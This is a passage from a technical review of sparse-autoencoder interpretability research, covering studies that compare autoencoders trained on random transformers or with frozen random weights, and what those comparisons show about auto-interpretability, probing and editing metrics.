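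The choice of facts probably explains much of the large gap. To determine which discs are black after 30 moves of Othello, a network has to combine the moves, since later ones flip discs that earlier ones placed. Random layers are poor at this, as they were at word order and grammatical dependencies. Karvonen and colleagues note that many latents of the trained models reflected surface properties, such as the presence of certain tokens. Their scores exclude these latents, on which a random model would have the best chance of matching a trained one.

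Board games are also much narrower than ordinary text, and Karvonen and colleagues warned that their scores might not carry over to other domains. They tested one layer of models that are small even compared with Gemma-2-2B. Bricken and colleagues used ordinary text for their control, but they tested only a single layer and did not compute a score. In 2025, Heap and colleagues scored autoencoders on larger trained and random transformers, using ordinary text.

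## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models that share one design, and on copies with random weights. They scored autoencoders from layers throughout five models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The 2023 control had covered one layer of a small transformer, and researchers had judged its results by inspection. In many cases, autoencoders trained on the random models scored about as well as those trained on the original models.

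### Five versions of each model

The experiment used every model in five conditions.

| Condition | Token embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, at the trained scale |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | Random, at the trained scale | Random, at the trained scale |
| Step-0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
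| Control | New noise at every occurrence | Trained |

Heap and colleagues re-randomized each model by redrawing every weight matrix from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. This keeps the weights' typical size but removes any arrangement that training gave them. The step-0 models, which Pythia's developers saved before training began, have weights that are just as random but can differ a lot in size from trained weights. On the standard measures, the re-randomized models came closer than the step-0 models to the trained ones, most visibly in the L1 norm of the latents in the larger models. The result of a random baseline therefore depends partly on how the random weights are drawn.

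The control keeps the trained layers but replaces each token's embedding with new Gaussian noise every time the token appears. The word "cat" then has a different vector at each occurrence. The activations contain no information about the text, so no description of a latent should do better than chance.

This control is a very weak baseline. In all the other conditions, each token has a fixed vector, even if it is a random one, so the activations still reveal the input token. Heap and colleagues often stress that the random models are closer to the trained model than to the control, but this would probably be true of any network with fixed embeddings. Comparing the trained and random models directly is more informative.

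All the autoencoders in the main experiment used a TopK encoder with 32 active latents and had 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, from 32,768 for the smallest model to 262,144 for the largest. Heap and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, an open text dataset for training language models. They covered every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

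### Fuzzing, detection and AUROC

Heap and colleagues computed the auto-interpretability scores on 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptions and took the tests based on them.

A fuzzing test measures whether a description identifies the tokens on which a latent is active. Each text has some of its tokens marked. In about half of the texts, the latent is active on the marked tokens, and in the rest it is not. The language model has to decide, from the description alone, which texts are marked correctly. In a detection test, the texts have no marks, and the language model decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each text.

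An older method, simulation, has the language model predict how active the latent is on every token and correlates the predictions with the real values. This is far more expensive. EleutherAI, the research group whose software Heap and colleagues adapted, estimates that describing 1.5 million latents of the small model GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with its own method and Llama 3.1, and about $200,000 with earlier methods.

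The score for either test is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that the language model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. If the positive examples are rated 0.9 and 0.6 and the negative ones 0.7 and 0.2, the positive example has the higher rating in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

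### Trained and random models compared

In the fuzzing results for Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models nearly coincide, while the control stays close to chance. The gap between trained and random models is wider at smaller sizes. Scores rise with model size in every condition except the control, perhaps because the larger autoencoders have more latents, each of which can be more specific.

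The appendix of the published version lists fuzzing scores for individual latents of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers in each condition. The table gives the average scores for the earlier layers (0 to 12) and the later ones (16 to 28). It also gives the average token entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens.

| Condition | AUROC, earlier layers | AUROC, later layers | Entropy, earlier layers | Entropy, later layers |
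|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each figure averages only eight latents, and individual scores vary widely, so an AUROC difference of less than about 0.1 means little. Over all 16 latents, the trained model averages 0.85 and the three random ones between 0.84 and 0.87. The trends across layers are opposite, with the trained model ahead in the earlier layers and the random models ahead in the later ones. In the larger samples of 100 latents, the trained Pythia-6.9B's scores also decline in the later layers.

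Reconstruction scores were also similar. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan et al., 2024) reports results for Pythia-70M with the same autoencoder settings. Explained variance averaged 0.75 across the layers of the trained model (range 0.70 to 0.82) and 0.71 across the layers of a random model that kept the trained embeddings (range 0.63 to 0.80).

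One standard score measures how much of the damage from zeroing a model's activations is avoided by using a reconstruction instead. It makes sense only for the trained model. A random network predicts text very badly whether it receives its own activations, a reconstruction or zeros, so the differences between these cases are meaningless. This is unfortunate, because this score is the standard one most closely tied to what the model does.

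Heap and colleagues checked whether the similarity came from their settings. The results held with 1 billion training tokens instead of 100 million on two of the models, and with expansion factors from 16 to 128 on Pythia-160M. They also tried a crude autoencoder on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as the activation vector has entries and only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the normal autoencoders, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar to theirs. The score therefore does not reliably distinguish good autoencoders from poor ones, in addition to not reliably distinguishing trained networks from random ones. It does reflect some differences in quality, since autoencoders trained on just 1 million tokens scored much worse in the later layers.

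### Latents that follow one token

The similar scores come from different kinds of latents. Heap and colleagues suspected that autoencoders on random networks mostly learn to recognize particular tokens, and they measured this with token entropy. If $a_v$ is the total activation of a latent on the vocabulary item $v$, summed over the texts on which the latent is most active, then

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{a_v}{\sum_u a_u}.$$

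A latent's entropy is zero if all its activation falls on one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Among the latents listed in the appendix, entropy ranges from 0 to 0.74.

Entropy rises with depth in the trained model, from 0.14 in the earlier layers to 0.52 in the later ones, but stays low throughout the random models. One latent in layer 28 of a re-randomized model is active only on the ampersand and has an AUROC of 1.00. Another, in layer 24, responds to the word "vegetables" and scores 0.96. Such latents can score highly because a judge who knows the description only has to look for the token.

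Some latents of the random models respond to several unrelated tokens. The description of one such latent lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", and scores 0.92. A list like this works well in a fuzzing test although it does not name a concept. A description can also score high without fitting the latent's typical texts. One latent of a random model is described as "polite expressions of gratitude" with an AUROC of 0.95, but the five texts shown for it all contain the word piece "cou", as in "couple" or the French "découvrir". Perhaps the latent also responds to words of thanks, and the description and the test relied on examples containing them.

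Entropy alone does not measure abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The control has the highest entropy because its latents are active on arbitrary tokens. A latent can also have low entropy and still depend on context. One in layer 8 of the trained model has an entropy of only 0.06 and is active on the word "you", apparently when a text gives the reader advice. A latent that is active on "black", "Black" and "BLACK" would have higher entropy than one that is active on a single spelling, but it would not be more abstract.

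Entropy is more useful in combination with the AUROC. The later layers of the trained model have the same average entropy as the control, 0.52, but an AUROC of 0.79 compared with the control's 0.47. Their latents are active on many different tokens, yet a description can still predict where they activate. Heap and colleagues plotted the two measures against each other and found a clear negative relationship in the random models, where descriptions were less predictive for latents that covered more tokens. Only the trained model had latents that scored high on both measures.

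### When the description fails

The trained model's scores may decline partly because some of the descriptions are poor. One latent in layer 28 is active on pieces of the name "Procter & Gamble" in all five texts shown for it. A person reading those texts would recognize the company, but the language model described the latent as "short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and the AUROC was 0.71. Another latent, in layer 16, seems to follow house numbers in European addresses, such as "Hallenbadweg 4, 8610 Uster". Its description mentions only numbers used as identifiers or reference values, although the AUROC is still 0.96.

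These examples come from a small sample, but they suggest that the test favors random models. It gives higher scores to latents that a language model can describe easily, and those are the latents that follow one token. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, also from EleutherAI, argues more generally that such tests make it hard to separate the quality of an explanation from the interpretability of the latent. It therefore proposes measures that do not require a written description.

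### Where the sparsity comes from

A random network has learned nothing, so the structure an autoencoder finds in it must have another source. Heap and colleagues considered whether text is already sparse and the network preserves that sparsity, or whether the random network adds sparsity of its own.

Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of dictionary vectors, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

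$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z .$$

The result is a sparse sum with the same code $z$, but the dictionary is now $WD$ instead of $D$. In the earlier example, the dictionary vector $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with a weight of 5 gave (3, 4). An arbitrary matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1) turns $d_3$ into (−0.2, 2) and (3, 4) into (−1, 10), which is still 5 times the transformed $d_3$. An autoencoder trained on the transformed data could therefore find the same code with a new dictionary. If the original data contain a little Gaussian noise, $W$ transforms the noise too, but the argument is otherwise the same.

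The input of a language model is an extreme case of this. Each position holds one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the code has a single active entry and the embedding matrix is the dictionary, whether the embeddings are trained or random. The autoencoder for Pythia-6.9B has about five latents for every token in the vocabulary, more than enough for a dictionary of tokens. Later layers mix in information from other positions, but they add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so the original embedding remains part of the sum. This is probably why single-token latents appear even in the last layers of a random network.

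Real layers combine matrices with nonlinear steps such as ReLU. Heap and colleagues first looked at a case small enough to plot. They generated 10,000 points from three sparse features in two dimensions, forming a cloud with arms along the three feature directions. After the points passed through a random two-layer network with ReLU, the arms remained and fewer points lay between them, so the random network seemed to have made the sparse structure clearer.

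In a larger test, Heap and colleagues used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active in each input. For comparison, they generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features. They passed both datasets through a random two-layer network and trained separate autoencoders on the inputs and the outputs. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the autoencoders recovered the true features of the structured inputs almost perfectly. The outputs have no list of true features to check against, so they compared how sparse a code could be at a given explained variance.

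Before passing through the random network, the structured data could be encoded much more sparsely than the noise. Afterward, the noise could be encoded almost as sparsely as the structured data, probably because ReLU sets about half of the hidden units to zero for any given input, so the output is a sum over only the remaining units.

Heap and colleagues also tested pretrained GloVe word vectors and the embeddings of the Pythia models. These had a smaller advantage over Gaussian noise than the artificial data had, and passing them through a random network again allowed sparser codes. They used a single random seed for this test.

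Heap and colleagues left open which cause matters more in a full transformer. The toy networks have no attention or residual stream, and they were used to test how easily an autoencoder can encode the data, not whether its latents are interpretable. Added sparsity could help a random network get good reconstruction scores, but it cannot explain good auto-interpretability scores on its own, because those require some structure from the text to survive in the network. When the inputs are fresh noise, as in the control, the activations have no relation to the text, so no description of the text can predict them, however sparse they are.

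### A correct description of a random network

An autoencoder can correctly find a latent for "vegetables" in a random transformer, because the network gives this token its own vector and carries it forward through the layers. A random transformer may be easy to interpret, in which case a good method should score well on it.

The comparison with saliency maps supports this objection. Guided backpropagation failed its sanity check because its maps stayed almost the same when the network's weights were randomized. The autoencoder's latents do change, from ones that respond to text about companies or funerals to ones that respond to single tokens. The main thing that stays the same is their average score. The result also doesn't make a trained model's single-token latents suspect, since representing the current token is useful for predicting text.

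The objection is a convincing defense of autoencoders, but a high auto-interpretability score still isn't evidence of what a model learned, because a model that has learned nothing can score just as well.

Several commenters made similar points soon after the paper appeared, in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* One noted that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and that all three random-model examples in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Another blamed the evaluation method and bet that latents from random networks would be much worse than those from real language models. A third was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

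The version that Heap and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026 is more cautious than the first version, from January 2025. The first was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its abstract said that trained and random transformers produce similarly interpretable latents across model sizes and layers. Its introduction suggested that autoencoders offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The published version has a title about the metrics, and its abstract limits the similarity to "many settings". It calls the common scores "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommends random baselines along with measures of abstractness.

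The change fits the evidence better, because the experiments support a claim about average scores more strongly than one about autoencoders in general. Both versions contain the entropy results, which show that the latents of trained and random models differ.

### Other tests with random models

Lan and colleagues compared the latents themselves to test whether different language models contain similar features. In a later revision, they added random models to check that any similarity did not come just from the text. They matched each latent in one autoencoder with the most correlated latent in another, and discarded weak matches and those based on tokens such as punctuation. Then they measured whether the matched latents had similar relations to each other in the two autoencoders.

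Autoencoders on the trained and random versions of Pythia-70M had very low similarity, even at the same layer. The comparison is noisy, though. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts had an average similarity of only 0.38 at matching layers, where an autoencoder compared with itself scores 1. Only about 1 percent of the pairs from the trained and random models survived the filtering, compared with 2 to 4 percent in other comparisons with autoencoders of the same quality. The result still suggests that two autoencoders with almost equal explained variance can have largely different latents.

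*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders on the trained Pythia-1B with autoencoders on its step-0 version, using a wider range of scores. Autoencoders on the trained model scored only slightly higher on auto-interpretability, much as Heap and colleagues found, but clearly higher on sparse probing.

Two further scores gave contradictory results. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned an unwanted association, for example between profession and gender. It switches off the latents for gender and measures whether the probe then classifies professions more accurately. The trained model scored clearly higher on this test. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents for one concept and checks whether only the probe for that concept becomes less accurate. The random model scored higher on this test.

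The contradiction probably comes more from the scores than from the models. Chanin tested whether both scores were consistent between repeated runs, agreed with known features in artificial data and tracked progress in training. Both scores failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. That leaves sparse probing as the main evidence from SAEBench that training the network makes a difference. The trained network's advantage in sparse probing is plausible because concepts such as a person's profession depend on more than a single token, as do board positions in chess and Othello, where random models also did badly.

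Karvonen, Rager and colleagues also note that auto-interpretability scores often fail to distinguish between autoencoder architectures. This and the crude autoencoder of Heap and colleagues suggest that trained and random models score almost the same partly because of a general weakness in the metric.

*InterPLM* (2024) uses the same control outside language. It applies sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, and builds its baseline by shuffling the values within each weight matrix and bias of a version with 8 million parameters. The baseline autoencoders go through the same procedure as the real ones, including six training settings per layer and selection of the best autoencoder by how well its latents match known concepts, so the real ones do not benefit from better tuning. Proteins also have an advantage over text because databases list many of their properties,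 so a test does not have to depend on descriptions written by a language model.

Random controls are practical for language models of moderate size. Training and scoring the autoencoders on a single graphics processor took Heap and colleagues about 70 hours per condition for Pythia-6.9B and about one hour for Pythia-70M. But all these controls randomize the network and still train the autoencoder, so they cannot show how much the autoencoder's own training contributes. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by randomizing parts of the autoencoder instead.

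## Sparse autoencoders with frozen random weights

Korznikov and colleagues released their paper on frozen autoencoders in February 2026 and later revised it. They tested ordinary sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features before moving on to language models. They wanted to see whether an autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs well has also found the right features.

### Known features in artificial data

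They drew 3,200 feature directions $f_i$ at random in 100 dimensions and generated each input as a sparse sum,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i .$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and the strength $c_i$ is a random number near 1. On average, 20 features are active in an input. All features are equally frequent in one version of the data, while in the other their frequencies have a long tail, from about 6 in 100 inputs down to 3 in a million. The long-tailed version is closer to what researchers see in language models.

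The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data exactly. Korznikov and colleagues tried TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so some inputs get more active latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets values below it to zero. Matryoshka, here a variant of BatchTopK, also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest. A feature counts as recovered if some dictionary vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. The table gives the percentage of features recovered.

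| Design | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9 | 43 |
| BatchTopK | 0.1 | 9 |
| JumpReLU | 0.1 | 7 |
| Matryoshka | 0.03 | 7 to 9 |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU reached an explained variance of 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Evidently, an autoencoder can reconstruct much of its input using directions that don't match the true features. When the frequencies were long-tailed, explained variance was 0.71.

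The task is hard even when all features occur equally often, because so many directions in 100 dimensions must overlap. An active feature adds about 1 to the dot product of the input with its own direction. The other active features overlap randomly with that direction and add noise with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. The dot products for the 3,180 inactive features contain the same noise. Even if the encoder used the true directions, roughly two-thirds of the 20 largest dot products would belong to inactive features.

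TopK found nearly all the directions anyway, presumably because errors in individual codes average out over many inputs. The data therefore contain enough information to identify the features. The other designs failed because of how they work or how Korznikov and colleagues trained them. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in how it distributes the active latents among inputs. A drop from 99.9 to 0.1 percent after such a small change looks more like unstable training than a general limit of sparse autoencoders.

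The long-tailed result also depends on counting all features equally. Under this distribution, the most frequent 7 percent of features account for half of all activity, and the most frequent 43 percent for almost 99 percent. The autoencoders recovered almost only frequent features. The features they missed hardly affect the reconstruction, but would matter to someone looking for a rare concept.

Korznikov and colleagues assumed that features occur independently and expected more realistic data to be no easier. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides such data. Its standard model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its more general parent is, and many features tend to occur together. However, the features overlap less than those in the 100-dimensional test. A typical feature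 has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with its closest neighbor, compared with about 0.37 in that test.

On this data, autoencoders with 4,096 latents did much better than in the first test, where recovery almost completely failed. One score pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. Chanin reports averages between 0.56 and 0.79 for nearly all of a later set of 35 such autoencoders. The F1 score for detecting when the matched feature is active peaked at about 0.88 with Matryoshka autoencoders, while linear probes trained on the same activations reached 0.97. The autoencoders therefore recover the features only partially, even when the activations really are sparse sums of feature directions.

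The revised paper by Korznikov and colleagues also includes results on SynthSAEBench, which are harder to reconcile with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. With 100 active latents, the average cosine between true features and their closest dictionary vectors was 0.83 for TopK, about 0.5 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka was the worst of these four designs, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best at recovering features (they did not test TopK). The two teams averaged the cosines differently, which affects the level of the scores more than the order. Korznikov and colleagues also kept the hyperparameters from their own synthetic test, which may explain part of the disagreement.

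Both teams found that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well but recover features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested an autoencoder that uses matching pursuit, choosing its latents one at a time like the OMP encoders of Coates and Ng. It had the highest explained variance but poor feature recovery. When they reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, its reconstructions improved and its recovery got worse. The flexible encoder had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features. Bricken and colleagues had a similar worry when they chose a simple encoder over stronger algorithms.

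### Frozen baselines on language models

The experiments on real activations used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Meta's larger Llama-3-8B. For each autoencoder design, Korznikov and colleagues trained a normal version and three baselines: one with a frozen decoder, one with a frozen encoder, and one with a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose vectors must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random initial values. Each autoencoder had 32 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, or 73,728 for Gemma. The researchers trained every version on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, which took about 12 hours per autoencoder on one GPU.

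Korznikov and colleagues scored the autoencoders on reconstruction, auto-interpretability, sparse probing and editing. For auto-interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 randomly chosen latents and used each description to judge which of 100 text sequences activated the latent. Half of the sequences did. The score is the share of correct judgments, so guessing gives 0.5.

The editing score comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*. It tests whether one can change a single fact about an entity inside a model without disturbing the others. The dataset covers 3,552 cities, with attributes such as country, language and continent, and four other kinds of entity, including Nobel laureates and verbs. Suppose a researcher wants to edit the country of Paris. The model first reads a text about Tokyo, and the researcher records the part of its activations that is supposed to represent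 the country. The model then reads a text about Paris with that part replaced by the recorded values. If "Paris is in the country of" now continues with "Japan", the edit worked. If "People in Paris speak" still continues with "French", the edit left the language alone. The score is

$$\text{RAVEL} = \tfrac12\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}),$$

where Cause is how often the target attribute changes as intended, and Iso is how often the other attributes stay the same.

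Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test to sparse autoencoders for SAEBench. They encoded the activations for both cities and trained a mask to select which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turned the edited latents back into activations. The test therefore uses supervision to find a useful set of latents and does not require any single latent to represent "country".

An edit that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so it scores about 0.5. Replacing the whole activation vector should in principle also score about 0.5, since it changes the target but preserves nothing else. It scored 0.41 when Huang and colleagues tried it on Llama-2-7B. Their sparse autoencoder scored 0.49, no better than an edit that changes nothing, and their best supervised method scored 0.60. They chose latents with a classifier, while SAEBench uses a trained mask, so the two sets of scores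 are not directly comparable.

### Results by baseline

The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160. The probing columns show accuracy with one and with five latents, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| BatchTopK, soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
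| BatchTopK, frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| BatchTopK, frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU, fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU, soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU, frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| JumpReLU, frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen версion, the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure.

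The fully frozen versions are worse at reconstruction. The trained BatchTopK autoencoder leaves 15 percent of the variance unexplained, the frozen decoder 43 percent and the frozen encoder 52 percent. In editing, the trained autoencoder scores 0.22 higher than changing nothing, the frozen encoder 0.14 higher and the frozen decoder 0.05 higher.

With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of the BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7 on auto-interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues show some convincing examples, such as a latent that responds to the names of sports teams, but they took these from the top of a sample of 200. Random activation patterns produce some interpretable latents, but a much smaller share than training does.

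The gap in probing also depends on the number of latents. With one latent, the best BatchTopK baseline is 3 points behind. Chanin repeated the SAEBench tests on an unchanged autoencoder to estimate how much two single runs must differ to rule out noise. With one latent, that threshold is 3.5 points, so the gap could be noise. With five latents, the threshold is 1.2 points and the gap is 5 points. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines fall further behind with five latents, and suggest that learned latents complement each other better.

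At the other layers, trained autoencoders beat the best baseline in single-latent probing by 5 to 8 points on Gemma (layer 19), but by only 1 to 3 points on Llama. Editing hardly worked at either layer. The trained autoencoders scored 0.51 on Gemma and 0.53 on Llama, most of the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52, and an edit that does nothing would score about 0.51. These similar scores are therefore not evidence that frozen autoencoders edit as well as trained ones.

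The TopK design, which had recovered nearly all the features in the equal-frequency test, also had a narrow lead over its frozen versions on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that its success on artificial data does not carry over to real activations. But the scores might equally be too insensitive to show a difference, so a small gap is not enough to tell whether the trained autoencoder found the right features.

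### Scores that ignore the dictionary

Sparse probing and auto-interpretability use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the dictionary vectors of a trained autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, which kept each latent's activations the same but paired it with another latent's vector. He also tested a completely random autoencoder, with a threshold chosen to match the trained one's L0.

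| Autoencoder | Probing, five latents | Auto-interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled dictionary | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had no effect on probing and auto-interpretability but ruined editing. Probing and auto-interpretability scores measure only the encoder, which still trains freely when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen. A good auto-interpretability score for the soft-frozen version therefore shows that an encoder can learn clear activation patterns while its dictionary stays close to random. Only the frozen-encoder baseline directly tests whether random latents are interpretable.

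On both encoder scores, the fully random autoencoder beats guessing by about two-thirds as much as the trained one does. Someone who saw only its score of 0.744 could take it for a mediocre but working autoencoder, as Chanin warns. Still, it scores well below the trained autoencoder on all three tests, and the gaps are much larger than the noise. The metrics can therefore detect an effect of training if the baseline is random throughout.

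### How random is "soft-frozen"?

The soft-frozen decoder provides the closest matches, so the argument depends on how random it really is. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. That may sound like a small turn, but in 2,304 dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to each other. Suppose a dictionary vector starts at a random direction $r$, and a useful feature $f$ lies at right angles to it. Training may turn the vector as far as

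$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has length one, a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Every one of the 73,728 vectors can do this with a feature of its own.

Chance alone achieves far less. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one in $n$ dimensions is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.02 here. The best of $m$ random directions has a cosine of about

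$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 73{,}728}{2{,}304}} \approx 0.10 .$$

If training starts from this best-aligned random vector and turns it by 37 degrees, the alignment reaches 0.68. The constraint therefore permits an alignment six or seven times as strong as chance alone produces.

Several soft-frozen latents can also combine to approximate $f$. In their sum, the learned parts add up, while the random parts partly cancel because they point in unrelated directions. If four latents whose learned parts all point toward $f$ are active with equal strength, their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with $f$, and with ten latents the cosine is 0.92. An autoencoder with 160 active latents per input can combine some of them this way, which would help explain why the soft-frozen version reconstructs so much better than the frozen decoder.

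Korznikov and colleagues present a calculation that seems to support the opposite view. They put the probability that a given feature direction lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting vector at no more than about $5 \times 10^{-316}$. The calculation is correct, and it shows that no soft-frozen vector will ever point exactly at a chosen feature. But it does not rule out a cosine of 0.6, so it does not support their conclusion that the good scores must come from vanishingly small adjustments to random directions.

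The soft-frozen results show that RAVEL scores hardly depend on accurate dictionary vectors. At least 64 percent of each vector's squared length comes from its random initialization, yet editing works as well as with a freely trained dictionary. A high editing score is therefore weak evidence that individual vectors point exactly along the model's features.

Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because, after 5 percent of the steps in normal training, a JumpReLU autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.80, not far below its final 0.86, while most of its dictionary vectors had barely moved. After 10 percent, explained variance was 0.82 and the vectors' cosine similarities with their starting points were near 0.8. They suspect "lazy training", in which a network with many parameters lowers its loss through small changes to all of them without learning new features. However, their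 measurements cover only the beginning of training.

### Chance alignment when activations are uneven

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing results to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance, but a best cosine of 0.10 seems too low to explain the results. Coates and Ng attributed the success of random image patches to coverage, but their patches had only 108 dimensions, where the best of 1,600 random directions reaches a cosine of about 0.37. Reaching 0.37 in 2,304 dimensions would take about $10^{68}$ vectors.

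But this estimate treats all directions as equally important, and the activations of language models are anisotropic, meaning that they vary much more in some directions than in others. What matters for probing is whether a latent and a feature respond to the same inputs. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the dot products of the inputs with a latent's encoder vector $e$ and with a feature direction $f$ have the correlation

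$$\rho = \frac{e^\top \Sigma f}{\sqrt{(e^\top \Sigma e)(f^\top \Sigma f)}} .$$

When the variance is the same in every direction, ρ is the cosine. If $f$ is a principal direction of the data and carries a share $s$ of the total variance, a random $e$ typically has a correlation of about $\sqrt{s}$ with it, and the best of $m$ reaches roughly $\sqrt{2 s \ln m}$. With 73,728 random latents and equal variance, $s = 1/2304$ and the best correlation is again 0.10. For a direction with 1 percent of the variance, the best correlation is between 0.4 and 0.5.

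Chance alignment is therefore plausible for broad properties that account for much of the variance. Most probing tasks in SAEBench test for properties of this kind, such as the language of a text or the topic of a news story. Chance alignment remains implausible for a rare, specific feature in a direction with little variance, so a random baseline would probably do worse on such features.

The frozen decoders show directly that anisotropy affects reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues drew the random vectors in two ways, uniformly or with the same covariance as real activations. On layer 12 of Gemma, the frozen BatchTopK decoder reached an explained variance of 0.43 with uniform vectors and 0.57 with matched ones. On Llama, the corresponding values were 0.27 and 0.43. The table uses the matched vectors, so its "random" dictionary depends on the covariance of real activations, much as the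 random weights of Coates and Ng benefited from whitening.

For frozen encoders, matching the covariance lowered explained variance from 0.48 to 0.11, probably because most of the latents then respond to the same few dominant directions. The way the random weights are drawn had also affected the results for random transformers, and here the better choice differs between the encoder and the decoder. One frozen decoder on Llama, with JumpReLU and matched covariance, explained no variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, so a baseline can also fail for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to test.

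### From a verdict on autoencoders to a test for metrics

The abstract of the first version said that sparse autoencoders recover only 9 percent of true features and so fail at their core task. It concluded that sparse autoencoders in their current state do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. That version's appendix already contained the much better TopK results.

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report the recovery rate of 7 to 9 percent for three of the four designs. They now conclude that current metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". The experiments support only this weaker claim, and Heap and colleagues had narrowed their own claim in the same way.

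The revised paper also recommends that anyone proposing a new design train all three frozen baselines on the same data with the same hyperparameters, evaluate them on every metric that supports the claim, and use several random seeds where feasible. It recommends reading the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail, which makes sense here because the results vary so much between metrics.

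### Random nulls for stability

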